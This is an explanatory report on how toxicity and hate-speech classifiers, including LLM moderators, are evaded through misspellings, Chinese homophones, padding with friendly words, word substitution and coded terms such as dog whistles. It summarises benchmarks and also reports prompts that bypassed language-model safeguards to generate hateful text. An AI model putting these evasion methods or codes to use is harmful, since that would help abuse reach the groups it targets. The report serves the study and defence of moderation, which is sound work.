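Jigsaw's main technical answer was to do without a fixed vocabulary. The model that Lees and colleagues built for Perspective starts from bytes and gives each byte a vector. At every position in the text, it forms candidate blocks of one, two, three and four bytes and condenses each block into a single vector. It then scores the blocks and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The vector for position i is the weighted sum

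x(i) = P₁(i)X₁(i) + P₂(i)X₂(i) + P₃(i)X₃(i) + P₄(i)X₄(i)

where X₂(i), for example, is the vector of the two-byte block at that position and P₂(i) is its weight. Because the model learns the scoring during training, it can learn which groupings of letters help to identify abuse. An extra letter in "idiot" should mainly disturb the blocks around it. With a fixed vocabulary, the same letter can replace the word's only token with several unrelated ones.

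Lees and colleagues tested this by randomly replacing up to 50% of the letters in English comments with substitutes that readers might still recognise. They measured each classifier's performance by AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. On unaltered text, the new model did about as well as the others tested, including the existing version of Perspective. It did better than all of them at every level of alteration, but its performance also fell as more letters were replaced.

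After further training on comments in which 30% of the letters had been changed, the new model returned to an AUC of 86.0%, the same as on plain text. mT5-small, which has a fixed vocabulary, reached 84.5% after the same training, 2.1 points below its own result on plain text. These figures support the new design, but the further training used the same kind of substitution as the test. Lees and colleagues also say they didn't try to imitate real evasion. Their software changed letters throughout each comment, whereas a writer trying to get past a filter can change just the insult.

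A model that reads text in smaller units can still miss toxic comments with altered spelling. ELMo, an earlier language model that builds its word vectors from characters, lost 36% of its recall in Kurita and colleagues' test on Wikipedia comments with altered and added words. BERT, which uses word pieces, lost about 35%. Look-alike letters such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" have different bytes, so a byte-level model has to learn from examples that one can stand in for the other.

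Jigsaw launched the new model on 9 December 2021, but only for ten languages that Perspective hadn't previously supported. English and the other existing languages kept their old models, and Jigsaw planned to move them over later. Results for the new model therefore may not describe the English scores that a site received in early 2022.

Perspective seems to have learned the 2017 examples. Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, resubmitted Hosseini and colleagues' altered phrases and found that they now got high scores. Kahu and Ahuja posted the paper in May 2025, but the most recent works it cites are from spring 2019, so they probably ran the check around then. If so, the improvement came before the byte-level model and wasn't caused by it. Jigsaw published no log of its updates, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, so outsiders can't tell when the scores rose or why.

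In the same paper, other alterations moved up to 86.8% of a collection of hateful tweets out of the top band of toxicity scores or left them with no score. So the weakness remained even though the old examples no longer worked. The invented logistic classifier shows how this can happen. If its developer adds "idiiot" to the training data, the misspelling may acquire its own weight of 3.66, which brings the score back up to 0.84, but that weight doesn't apply to other misspellings. If each of the five letters in "idiot" had three readable substitutes, there would be 4⁵ − 1 = 1,023 altered versions, even without adding or removing letters. A classifier has to learn what these versions have in common, and high scores on a few well-known examples don't show that it has.

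Later studies also found weaknesses. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, tested Perspective after its 2022 update on a new set of deliberately difficult sentences and found serious shortcomings in several categories of toxicity. *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026) measured the effect of random typing errors on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that is still in wide use. The measure was F1, which combines precision and recall:

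F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Deleting 15% of the characters in 3,000 tweets lowered RoBERTa's F1 for hate speech from 97.5% to 76.2%. A modified version of the model lost 18.9 points, compared with RoBERTa's 21.3. Nobody chose the deletions to deceive either model, so careless typing can also lower F1 considerably.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, found that deliberately altered texts could push the accuracy of leading toxicity classifiers almost to zero. They traced much of the failure to individual attention heads, the components that determine how strongly each token affects the others. Switching off a single head recovered up to 70.4 percentage points of accuracy on altered texts for RoBERTa, and 37.3 points for the LLM moderator Llama Guard 2. Accuracy on plain text fell by at most 0.6 points. This suggests that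 some of the weakness can be repaired, and that an operator who moves from a small classifier to an LLM moderator may still face it.

### Words that sound alike in Chinese

Chinese writers can disguise a word without an obvious misspelling. Many characters share a pronunciation or differ only in tone, so a writer can replace an offensive character with an innocent one that sounds the same or nearly the same. The classifier then receives ordinary characters rather than strange fragments, and their well-learned vectors represent the wrong meanings.

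*Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that literally means "This building is sheltered from the wind" but, read aloud, sounds like "This idiot has gone crazy". When the researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to explain its judgement step by step, its explanation was orderly but missed the insult, describing the sentence as an ordinary statement with no hidden wordplay. An English-style spelling checker would also find nothing wrong, since every character is correct.

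Two studies measured this effect. For *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) started with 4,582 Chinese sentences, half of them offensive. They used software to replace 30% of the characters in each sentence with similar-sounding ones, and made a second version that replaced words with emoji. They chose 30% because higher rates made the sentences hard to understand.

| Method | F1, plain | F1, sound-alike characters | F1, emoji |
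|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.300 | 0.003 | not tested |
| COLDetector, a trained classifier | 0.625 | 0.582 | 0.615 |
| GPT-4o | 0.796 | 0.727 | 0.754 |

These scores are for instructions in Chinese, and F1 is averaged over offensive and harmless sentences. The word list performed poorly even before the substitutions, partly because the researchers had preferred harmless sentences that contained swear words, and it was useless afterward. GPT-4o's score fell much less, but the test replaced characters mechanically from a dictionary, and people are more inventive than that.

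Guo and colleagues collected 500 real posts from RedNote, a large Chinese social media platform. Every post contained a sound-based substitution, but only half were offensive. The others were mostly jokes or typing errors, so a model couldn't succeed by treating every substitution as an insult. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o3-mini, was right about 87.7% of the posts it flagged but caught only 54.4% of the offensive ones, which gives an F1 of 0.672. GPT-4o missed 141 of the 250 offensive posts and wrongly flagged 6 of the harmless ones. When asked to reason step by step, it missed 157 offensive posts.

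The hardest posts were those that replaced one Chinese character with another. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had an F1 of 0.528 on these, compared with 0.832 on posts that spelled the sound in Latin letters. Latin letters in a Chinese sentence are a visible sign that something needs decoding.

One possible remedy is to give the model both the original text and its pinyin, the standard way of writing Mandarin sounds in Latin letters. The two studies' findings appear to conflict. Xiao and colleagues concluded that pinyin made performance worse, while Guo and colleagues found that it helped. With pinyin, GPT-4o missed 125 offensive posts instead of 141, and its F1 rose from 0.597 to 0.651.

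The disagreement shrinks when the results are compared model by model. In Xiao and colleagues' own results, pinyin raised GPT-4o's F1 on sound-alike sentences from 0.727 to 0.741. The losses on those sentences were in three smaller open models. But pinyin also lowered GPT-4o's F1 on plain sentences from 0.796 to 0.763. An operator might therefore test pinyin with its chosen model, then use it as a second check on suspicious posts instead of adding it to every post.

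The RedNote figures aren't evasion rates, because nobody tested the same posts in plain wording. GPT-4o might have missed some of the 141 posts anyway. Guo and colleagues also chose posts because they contained substitutions, and left out those that were unclear without context. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so a site that uses a newer one needs new results.

Findings from Chinese may not apply even to neighbouring languages such as Korean, which spells out sounds with an alphabet. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025), a classifier trained on disguised Korean text had its lowest error rate on sound-based changes, at 27%, compared with 35% on changes to spacing and syllable structure and 36% on inserted symbols or emoji.

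## How changed and added words lower a score

A trained classifier has learned which words tend to accompany abuse. Even without any misspelling, replacing those words removes evidence the classifier relies on, and surrounding them with friendly words makes that evidence count for less.

### Lost and diluted evidence

A single word can account for most of a high score. When Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, inserted a swear word into "You are great", Perspective's score rose from 0.03 to 0.82. Removing such a word from an abusive comment can lower the score just as sharply. An insult can also be reworded to contain no such word, as in "You have the brains of a teapot".

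Dilution works differently because it leaves the insult in the text. The invented classifier in the previous section added up its evidence, so a word with a weight of zero made no difference. Suppose another classifier instead averages the weights of all the words in a comment and uses the average as z in the same formula. "Idiot" has a weight of 14. Ordinary words have a weight of −2, because they are more common in acceptable comments, and friendly words −4.

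| Comment | Average weight (z) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an idiot" | (14 − 3 × 2) / 4 = 2 | 0.88 |
| The same, plus 4 ordinary words | (14 − 7 × 2) / 8 = 0 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus 12 ordinary words | (14 − 15 × 2) / 16 = −1 | 0.27 |
| The same, plus 4 friendly words | (14 − 3 × 2 − 4 × 4) / 8 = −1 | 0.27 |
| "You are a turnip" | (−4 × 2) / 4 = −2 | 0.12 |

Four friendly words lower the score as much as twelve ordinary ones. If the padding is in separate sentences, "You are an idiot" still scores 0.88 when scored on its own. Neural networks don't take a plain average like this, but many condense a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, so a long friendly passage can still outweigh a short insult.

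Gröndahl and colleagues describe the problem as judging "prevalence" instead of "presence". A letter that contains an insult is insulting however polite the rest of it is, but a classifier that weighs the whole text lets the polite words offset the insult. A word list doesn't have this weakness, since it acts on "idiot" however long the post is. Researchers had described the same problem in spam filters by 2005.

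### Seven detectors in 2018

Gröndahl and colleagues rebuilt seven hate speech detectors from four earlier papers. Two of them analyzed runs of one to five characters, and the other five analyzed words. The researchers then applied six automatic changes to the hateful test texts: two kinds of misspelling, two changes to word boundaries, and two ways of adding words. The table gives the range of F1 scores for hateful texts.

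| Change | Two character-based detectors | Five word-based detectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.43–0.76 |
| Letters swapped inside words | 0.55–0.60 | 0.23–0.40 |
| Digits in place of letters | 0.59–0.61 | 0.00–0.19 |
| Spaces added inside words | 0.75 | 0.04–0.43 |
| Spaces removed | 0.54–0.56 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Common English words added | 0.48–0.50 | 0.04–0.64 |
| Words typical of non-hateful texts added | 0.47–0.48 | 0.01–0.50 |

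Removing the spaces disabled every word-based detector, because each text became one long unknown word. The character-based detectors could still use most of the character sequences they had learned, losing only those that included a space. Changing a letter likewise breaks only the sequences that contain it.

Added words did the most damage to the character-based detectors. Adding words leaves every letter of an insult in place, so reading characters instead of whole words doesn't protect against it. One word-based detector was barely affected, with F1 falling from 0.50 to 0.45 at worst. It classified tweets as hateful, merely offensive or neither, and most of its training tweets were in the offensive class. Neutral words were poor evidence of offensiveness, so adding them seldom moved a hateful tweet into the offensive class.

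The comparison between character-based and word-based detectors isn't entirely fair, because both character-based detectors were trained on Wikipedia comments and all the word-based ones on tweets. The training data mattered a great deal. Adding common words lowered one word-based detector's F1 score from 0.76 to 0.64, but lowered the score of another with the same design, trained on different tweets, from 0.69 to 0.18.

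The researchers also tried Perspective on the nine phrases from the 2017 test. The old respellings had mostly stopped lowering scores by then, but when the researchers removed the spaces and added one friendly word, all nine phrases scored between 0.15 and 0.37. They didn't test the two changes separately on Perspective, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the added word.

### Hateful text from language models

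A language model can write hateful text that contains no listed words to replace. For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, about half of them toxic and half harmless. Only 1.8% contained a swear word or slur. People who checked 792 of the statements thought humans had written about 90% of them.

On the checked statements, two existing classifiers had an AUC of only 57%, little better than guessing. Some of these statements were especially hard because the researchers had used the scores of one of the classifiers, HateBERT, to steer GPT-3 towards text that HateBERT would misjudge. Training on ToxiGen raised HateBERT's AUC to 96% on the checked statements. On three collections of mostly human-written text, its AUC rose from 47–60% to 66–71%. The classifiers could therefore learn to recognise some hate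 without listed words, but much less reliably when the text came from elsewhere.

In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested eight widely used detectors on machine-written hate. They prompted six language models to write about 34 identity groups, both with the models' safeguards working and with prompts that bypassed them. Researchers then labelled 3,641 of the texts as hateful and 4,197 as non-hateful by hand. TweetHate, an open model, did best, with an F1 of 0.864. OpenAI's moderation service reached 0.852 and Perspective 0.821. All eight did worse on human-written comments, where Perspective's F1 was 0.679, so text isn't harder to classify merely because a machine wrote it.

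The detectors had more trouble with text from GPT-4 than with text from GPT-3.5. Perspective's F1, for example, fell from 0.878 to 0.621. Many of the errors were false positives, so evasion doesn't explain the whole drop. GPT-4 swore in 53% of its non-hateful texts, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5, and Perspective classified only 46.3% of GPT-4's non-hateful texts correctly, down from 81.5% for GPT-3.5.

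Much of the hate in HateBench was openly abusive. In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) studied hostility presented as a reasonable-sounding argument, such as an appeal to public safety that leads readers to conclude that a group should be expelled. They had a language model rewrite 4,745 hateful posts in three increasingly subtle versions that expressed the same views. Twelve models, from small classifiers to LLM moderators, then judged them.

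| Version | Average share detected | Share detected by GPT-5-mini | Share that people found hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original post | 76.8% | 91.6% | not tested |
| Reasoned argument | 43.5% | 70.4% | 85.0% |
| Argument that only hints at the group | 32.9% | 49.4% | 76.0% |
| Post that also veils its hostility | 21.2% | 49.8% | 64.0% |

For the last column, three trained annotators checked whether a reader could infer a hostile view from each of 500 sampled cases. A model that agreed perfectly with them would flag only 64% of the subtlest posts. Compared with that, GPT-5-mini's 49.8% is fairly good, but the average of 21.2% is still poor. The main test included no harmless posts, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

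Su and colleagues also gave three models the unstated conclusion that links each post to its hostile message. Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, then detected 92.4% of the subtlest posts, up from 23.0%. The researchers conclude that such models can recognise hostility but often fail to work out what a post implies. That is plausible, although stating the implication also reveals much of the answer.

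### When the low score is correct

Changes to words are more likely than small changes to letters to remove the hateful meaning, and when they do, the low score is correct. Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019, *White-to-Black*) changed individual characters in toxic sentences, and Perspective misclassified 42% of the altered sentences. People judged 87.6% of a sample of such sentences toxic, compared with 89.8% of unaltered ones.

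Software that replaces words can remove the insult altogether. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which "incompetent idiots running Seattle" became "capable geeks running Seattle". The attack software counted the classifier's low score for the new sentence as a success, but the low score was correct. In another example, "imbecile" became "knucklehead", and the sentence was still an insult.

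Zhu and colleagues collected about 937,000 altered texts from 25 attack methods that changed characters, words or both. People judged 88.5% of a sample to be still toxic. Only 28% of the collection passed the researchers' automatic quality checks, but the rest had not necessarily lost their meaning. About half of the collection was duplicates, and the final check, for toxicity, removed 34% of the texts that reached it, although people had judged only about 12% of those texts non-toxic.

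Among the texts that passed the checks, Llama Guard missed 77.2% of those based on Wikipedia comments. NeMo Guardrails, a moderation tool that used GPT-3.5, missed only 8.9%, but it also flagged 60.3% of a set of harmless comments that the researchers had altered to provoke false positives. Llama Guard flagged 3.5% of the harmless comments.

Research on other kinds of text also casts doubt on claims that replacing words preserves meaning. When Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tightened the limits on meaning and grammar to match human judgement in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. Chiang (2022) found in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* that four widely used methods often chose words that were ungrammatical or changed the sense. In *Robustness of Misinformation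 Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), human judges found that 7% of altered texts from a fact-checking task kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense.

Replacing words probably changes the meaning of hateful text less often than that of factual text. Changing one name or date can turn a factual claim into a different claim, but an insult only has to remain insulting to the same people. In HateBench, Shen and colleagues used software to alter 120 machine-written hateful texts that Perspective and two other detectors had flagged, to try to get them past the detectors. They then checked samples of about 30 texts to see whether they were still hateful towards the same group. Multiplying the share that passed by the share that was still hateful gives a rough evasion rate, the share of flagged texts that pass after alteration and keep their hateful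 meaning.

| Change | Passed Perspective | Still equally hateful | Estimated evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 78.2% | 76.0% | 59% |
| Words, by the most successful method | 96.6% | 73.3% | 71% |
| Whole text paraphrased by a language model | 82.4% | 34.8% | 29% |

Most of the paraphrased texts that seemed to evade detection probably deserved their low scores. Word replacement often removed the name of the targeted group, because group names are among the words that most affect these detectors and the software tended to replace them. When the researchers prevented it from replacing those names, 85.2% of the texts passed and 95.4% kept their meaning, for an estimated evasion rate of 81%. The detectors therefore do have this weakness, though the raw success rates exaggerate it.

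The most successful word-replacement attack submitted an average of 207 to 329 versions of each text, depending on the detector. When the researchers prepared the texts on a substitute model instead, between 21% and 50% passed the real detector on the first attempt.

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* and largely confirmed the results. With a new sample of 120 texts, success rates were about six percentage points lower on average. One likely reason is that the original sample contained borderline texts, including six that OpenAI's detector scored as non-hateful before any alteration. Becker and colleagues also report that a text counted as passing Perspective only if it scored below 0.356. A site that acts only on Perspective scores above 0.8 would miss all of those texts and perhaps others.

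The repeat study also tried the original prompts on newer language models. GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, both from OpenAI, produced no hateful texts, but an open model from Mistral produced 1,253 in 1,836 attempts. Safeguards in some models therefore don't stop people from generating hateful text with others.

OpenAI's newer moderation model resisted most of the attacks slightly better than the old one. Unrestricted word replacement succeeded slightly more often against the new model, but it had often changed the names of groups, and Becker and colleagues consider the low scores plausibly correct in those cases. When the software had to keep those names, its success rate was 13 percentage points lower than against the old model. Even the least effective attack, which changed only characters, got 66.7% of the newly sampled texts past the new model, and the researchers judged about 80% of its successful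 texts to be as hateful as before.

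## How coded vocabulary avoids a score

The invented classifier that scored "idiot" at 0.84 would probably not treat "lighthouse" as abuse, even on the forum where members use it to mean "idiot". If "lighthouse" has a weight of zero, "You are a lighthouse" scores 0.12, the same as a comment with no insult. Cleaning the text doesn't help, because the characters and spelling are already standard and nothing in the comment shows what members mean by the word.

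An operator who learns the code could give "lighthouse" the same weight as "idiot". "You are a lighthouse" would then score 0.84, but so would "The lighthouse opens at ten". Correcting "idiiot" to "idiot" is much less risky because hardly anyone uses that spelling to mean anything else.

### Kinds of coded term

| Kind | Example | Where the hidden meaning comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Dog whistle | "cosmopolitan" for "Jewish" | An old stereotype of Jews as rootless |
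| Euphemism | "tidying up the street" for driving a family out (invented) | A mild phrase for a harsh act |
| Number | 88 for "Heil Hitler" | H is the eighth letter of the alphabet |
| Emoji | A juice box for Jews | The English words sound alike |
| Newly coined word | "lighthousery" for stupidity (invented) | An existing code with a new ending |

These kinds overlap. A dog whistle is any coded term, including a number or an emoji, whose harmless reading lets the speaker deny the hateful one. For example, someone with 88 in a username may have been born in 1988. Euphemisms often hide very little, and their main purpose may be to make an idea sound acceptable. Dearden's *Far-right extremists using euphemisms to spread mainstream violent and racist ideas* describes a report that found both this motive and a wish to avoid moderation.

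A newly coined word, unlike other coded words, may split into fragments that are unfamiliar to the classifier. Misspellings split the same way, but a coined word has no standard spelling to restore.

### A test with 340 dog whistles

Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, compiled what was then the largest glossary of dog whistles, using academic papers, news coverage, blogs and community wikis. It contains 340 English terms, mostly American, with more than 1,000 variants. Racist, transphobic and antisemitic terms are the most common, with over 70 entries each. By the paper's categories, 135 of the terms refer to a group of people, 118 to a policy, value, joke or other idea, and 87 only signal something about the speaker. A moderator who looks only for substitute group names would miss most of the glossary.

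To see how such terms affect a toxicity score, the researchers took 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck, each with a gap for a group of people, and filled the gaps with plain group names, slurs or dog whistles. They then sent the 7,665 sentences to Perspective. Sentences with dog whistles scored lower on average than those with either plain group names or slurs. This held for racism, antisemitism and transphobia, and for Perspective's severe toxicity and identity attack scores as well as its main toxicity score. The paper describes Perspective's ratings of the dog whistle sentences as "far less toxic" than its ratings of those with plain group names.

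Slurs also scored lower on average than plain group names, and the gap was widest for antisemitic slurs. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that Perspective may not have recognised some slurs as names for groups. A slur that a classifier has never learned works much like a coded term.

The test shows that Perspective's scores depended heavily on whether a sentence named its target in words the model recognized. The averages don't give an evasion rate, because they can't be used to work out how many sentences would fall below a particular threshold. The experiment also didn't measure whether readers still understood the altered sentences as hateful. A sentence expressing hatred of "cosmopolitans" might be a complaint about well-travelled people, and a one-sentence test has no other context to rule that out, so some of the drop in scores may be correct. Real writers can also choose a code that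 suits the sentence, and their readers can use the rest of the conversation to interpret it.

Mendelsohn and colleagues also asked GPT-3 what the terms in the glossary meant. Across 5,760 answers, it gave the hidden meaning of 80.3% of the terms at least once. Only 8.5% of answers were right when the prompt neither defined a dog whistle nor hinted at a secret meaning, compared with 54.3% when it did both. GPT-3 did better on terms from offline politics (56.0%) than on internet slang (29.4%).

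When the researchers asked GPT-3 to list dog whistles, it produced 69.4% of the offline terms in the glossary but only 12.9% of the online ones, possibly because it had learned the terms from articles explaining them, and journalists write more about politicians' speeches than about forum slang. Newer models were trained on more text, perhaps including this glossary, so the percentages are out of date. A model that learns codes from explanations will still miss a code until outsiders explain it.

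### The company-name code of 2016

In September 2016, Google announced that it would use machine learning against online abuse through the Jigsaw project that led to Perspective. On 22 September, posters in a thread on /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan, urged users to replace racist slurs with the names of technology companies and products, such as "Google" for Black people and "Skype" for Jews.

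According to Couts, in *Racist trolls are using code words to screw over Google*, the users originally wanted to make Google censor its own name, not to hide their meaning. They hoped its software would learn to treat these names as slurs. Couts expected the plan to fail, partly because the software could supposedly tell racist uses of "Google" from ordinary ones. That confidence in the software looks misplaced, because Perspective's scores in the 2017 test depended mostly on known insults. Meanwhile, some people had begun to use the code in earnest.

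The code caught on quickly on /pol/, where it started. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016) found that on the day of the thread, "google" appeared there at more than five times its normal rate and "Skype" at almost double. The spike had ended by 26 September, but both words remained more common than before and seem to have become part of the board's vocabulary.

The same researchers searched a 1% sample of public tweets for five hashtags linked to the campaign. On the busiest day, the most popular hashtag appeared in 5 of 3 million tweets. They contrast this with the amount of press coverage. Their count leaves out tweets that used the code without a hashtag, so it probably understates how far the code spread.

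Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017), in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, searched for the code words themselves. They collected over a million tweets from 23 September to 18 October and kept about 250,000 unique English ones. Use of the code peaked around 4 October. They link the peak to the second presidential debate, which is doubtful because that debate took place on 9 October.

The researchers labelled 1,999 of the tweets by hand, counting a tweet as hateful only if it used a code word to target a community. They labelled as harmless a tweet about calling family on Skype, and another that used the code to warn a racist user that other people had worked it out. They then trained a simple classifier on which words appeared in each tweet. It caught 873 of the 1,048 hateful tweets (83%) and wrongly flagged 236 of the 951 harmless ones (25%).

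The classifier could do this because a coded tweet usually contains other words. Far-right hashtags, violent verbs and the triple parentheses that antisemites put around Jewish names were all more common in the hateful tweets. Each was a weak clue on its own. Even the strongest, a campaign hashtag, had a correlation of only 0.149 with hatefulness, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

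More than half of the labelled tweets were hateful, a much higher share than in ordinary traffic. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 tweets mentioning these companies are hateful. With the same error rates, the classifier would catch about 83 of them and wrongly flag about 2,460 others, so only about 3% of the flagged tweets would be hateful. The classifier would be useful for choosing which tweets a person reads first, but not for removing them automatically.

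### From forums to mainstream feeds

The 2016 code began with a public call to action, but other terms spread over years through people who use both a fringe forum and a larger platform. *Lexical laundering* (Benzoni, 2026), a study for the extremism research group Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), traces slang from 4chan and similar forums into mainstream feeds. The title refers to how a word loses its visible link to extremism as it spreads, while insiders still recognise its original meaning.

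ISD used about 1,000 keywords to search more than 15 platforms for posts from September 2025 to March 2026. Only 30–50% of the posts that matched a keyword were relevant, so ISD used a language model to check every post against the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism. About 305,000 posts remained after this check. The model's F1 score against hand-coded samples was 0.87. Specialists had spent years developing the keyword list, but if a site blocked every post that matched it, at least half of the blocked posts would be irrelevant by ISD's standard.

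About a quarter of the posts came from 4chan, but ISD had kept only one in five of the 4chan posts it collected and estimates that the forum's real share was nearer 60%. Of 47,119 posts in which users abused one another with antisemitic language, 51% came from 4chan. Multiplying the 4chan posts by five to correct for the sampling raises that share to 84%. This may be too high, because ISD had also kept only some of the posts from several other large sources, and the correction doesn't adjust for that. Platforms also differ greatly in how much data they let researchers see, and Benzoni warns against reading the figures as a precise ranking.

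Benzoni describes four terms or word endings that have travelled different distances.

| Stage | Term | How far it has spread |
|---|---|---|
| Contained | Antisemitic compounds built on a homophobic slur | Nearly three-quarters of uses are on 4chan |
| Waiting for an event | An invented number that mocks the count of Holocaust victims | Steady on forums for years, then a sharp rise, mainly on X, from October 2023 |
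| Double meaning | A sneering word for processed food | Almost only on forums through 2023, then a surge on several platforms from late 2025 |
| Mainstream | The ending "-maxxing", for taking something to an extreme | Common slang, to which extremists now attach antisemitic words |

The compounds in the first row didn't spread, apparently because nobody could mistake them for harmless slang. The word for processed food spread much further. It comes from a conspiracy theory that Jewish elites spread unhealthy food to weaken everyone else, but it contains a Hebrew and Yiddish word that many outsiders don't know. Health and wellness creators took it up. One used it in 37 videos in six months, and one of that creator's posts drew 205,000 engagements. Some people still use it with the conspiracy theory in mind, while others just mean junk food. On X, people also use it for television and other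 mass entertainment.

The suffix "-maxxing" came from misogynistic forums for men who blame women for their lack of relationships, and it wasn't originally antisemitic. Most people who use it now probably know nothing about those forums. Extremists can keep attaching it to new words, so a list of complete words will always have gaps.

Benzoni chose these cases to illustrate the stages, so they don't show what share of new terms get that far. Benzoni says most fall out of use early, which is plausible, but gives no count. Benzoni also argues that newer moderation systems, which compare texts by meaning rather than exact words, fail for the same reason as human readers, because posts with these terms resemble ordinary talk about food or wellness, but reports no test of this. ISD's own model agreed well with human coders on posts already picked out by a keyword, so at least some models can recognise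 coded antisemitism when they are set up to look for it.

### Recognition and replacement

A coded term can stop working once the public recognizes it. During the 1988 US presidential election, an independent group that supported George Bush ran a television advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black man who had committed rape while on leave from prison. Horton's name then worked as a racial dog whistle, but it stopped working as one after critics publicly called the advertisement racist. Mendelsohn and colleagues traced the name through a century of speeches in the US Congress. In 1988 the speakers who used it were extremely conservative on average, but more liberal speakers soon began using it.

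Monitoring groups have explained 88 for many years, yet neo-Nazis still use it. How much a code loses when it is exposed may depend on its audience. A politician who wants to reach voters without alarming them loses the benefit once everybody understands the code, while someone writing for fellow neo-Nazis loses much less.

It is less clear how quickly new codes replace moderated ones. Benzoni describes a system that produces new terms faster than blocklists can add them. Magu and colleagues looked again at the users they had identified, found no new code words, and expected replacement to be slow. Settling the question would require comparing a platform's vocabulary before and after it began to remove a term, which neither study did. According to *Using LLMs to discover emerging coded antisemitic hate-speech in extremist social media* (2024), people also coin terms when the existing codes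 can't express a new idea, a reason that has little to do with enforcement.

Some codes start with an event in the news. After a Polish politician used a fire extinguisher on Hanukkah candles in parliament in late 2023, extremists adopted the fire extinguisher emoji almost immediately, according to ADL's *Coded Hate* (2025). ADL is an American organisation that monitors antisemitism and extremism.

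### Evidence from TikTok and the ADL

Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe (2025), in *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online*, studied the comments under one TikTok video that the Daily Mail posted in January 2025. The video showed Elon Musk making a gesture at Donald Trump's inauguration that many people saw as a Nazi salute, and it had 70 million views and 131,000 comments. The researchers collected comments by hand and found numbers, including 88 and one that refers to a false count of Holocaust victims, as well as emoji, song references and respelt Nazi slogans.

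The researchers chose the video for its high engagement and give no count of the coded comments, so the study can't show how common such comments are on TikTok, or even under that video. Decoding can also be uncertain. The researchers suggest that one comment, with the number 23 and a DNA emoji, "could possibly" refer to the supposed superiority of the white race, because W is the 23rd letter. That reading may be right, but the comment could also refer to the 23 pairs of chromosomes in human cells.

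A larger study, *Hate in Small Portions*, appeared in September 2026, also on the website of VOX-Pol, a research network on online extremism. The researchers used 34 hashtags to collect 20,965 German and English TikTok posts from January 2025 to February 2026. They kept only posts with more than 500 views and coded a weighted random sample of 2,446 by hand. About 3% were clearly antisemitic. Another 19% were ambiguous, allowing an antisemitic reading through hints, wordplay or numbers.

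The researchers say these figures don't estimate how common antisemitism is on TikTok, because they chose the hashtags and could find only posts that used them. Within the sample, ambiguous posts outnumbered explicit ones by about six to one. An operator who counts only explicit posts could miss most of the material that deserves a closer look, though the ambiguous posts were not necessarily all hateful.

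The ambiguous posts also tended to reach more people. Explicit posts had a median of about 1,800 views, and the most-viewed quarter had at least roughly 16,500 each. The most-viewed quarter of ambiguous posts had more than 27,000 each. This comparison doesn't prove that ambiguity caused the extra views, although VOX-Pol treats it as an advantage. TikTok may have removed or restricted some explicit posts before the researchers could count them, and many of the ambiguous posts belonged to a popular meme about a mythical Aryan civilisation inside a hollow earth.

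Scoring text alone can miss antisemitism on TikTok, because a caption, an image, a song and a hashtag may each be harmless but have an antisemitic meaning in combination. In one version of the meme, a road sign gives the distances to Auschwitz and the mythical civilisation next to the number from the false victim count. A classifier given only the caption cannot detect these references.

ADL's 2025 article lists 17 phrases, numbers and symbols, with screenshots of extremists using them. It can help moderators look up an unfamiliar expression. ADL didn't sample posts or count uses, so the list can't show how often any entry is hateful. Some entries are everyday phrases. ADL says that many uses are likely to be benign, and that nobody should treat a phrase or number as hateful without a clear extremist connection.

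### Deniability and correct low scores

In February 2026, a local politician from the German far-right party AfD shared a video with a written question about whether "an Austrian painter" had been right that elites drink children's blood. The video linked the word "elite" with a juice box emoji. To people who know the references, the painter is Hitler, the emoji means Jews, and the claim about blood comes from an old antisemitic myth. After a national outcry, the politician said she hadn't recognised any of these references and hadn't known that Hitler painted. VOX-Pol, which describes the case, doesn't try to establish whether she was telling the truth.

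Three such references in one sentence are harder to explain as an accident than one would be. But nobody can tell from the text whether the person who shared the post knew what the references meant, and a toxicity score doesn't measure that. A moderator can still judge what the post is likely to communicate, and can remove it or add a warning without deciding whether she is lying.

Some people who repeat a code don't understand it. GNET (2023), a research network on extremism and technology, describes a TikTok trend about hunting gnomes that carried an antisemitic meaning. Many users joined in because it looked like another silly joke, and some later deleted their videos and apologised. Their posts may have helped spread the trend, but treating those users as extremists would have been a mistake.

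Many other posts use coded words without the hateful meaning. *Coded term discovery for online hate speech detection* gives the example of "globalist", which antisemites use for Jews they accuse of being loyal to a world order instead of their own country. The hotel company Hyatt uses the same word as a compliment to members of its loyalty scheme. A low score is correct for a Hyatt advertisement, and may also be correct for a news report that quotes the code, a joke at the expense of the people who use it, or a warning like the one in Magu and colleagues' data.

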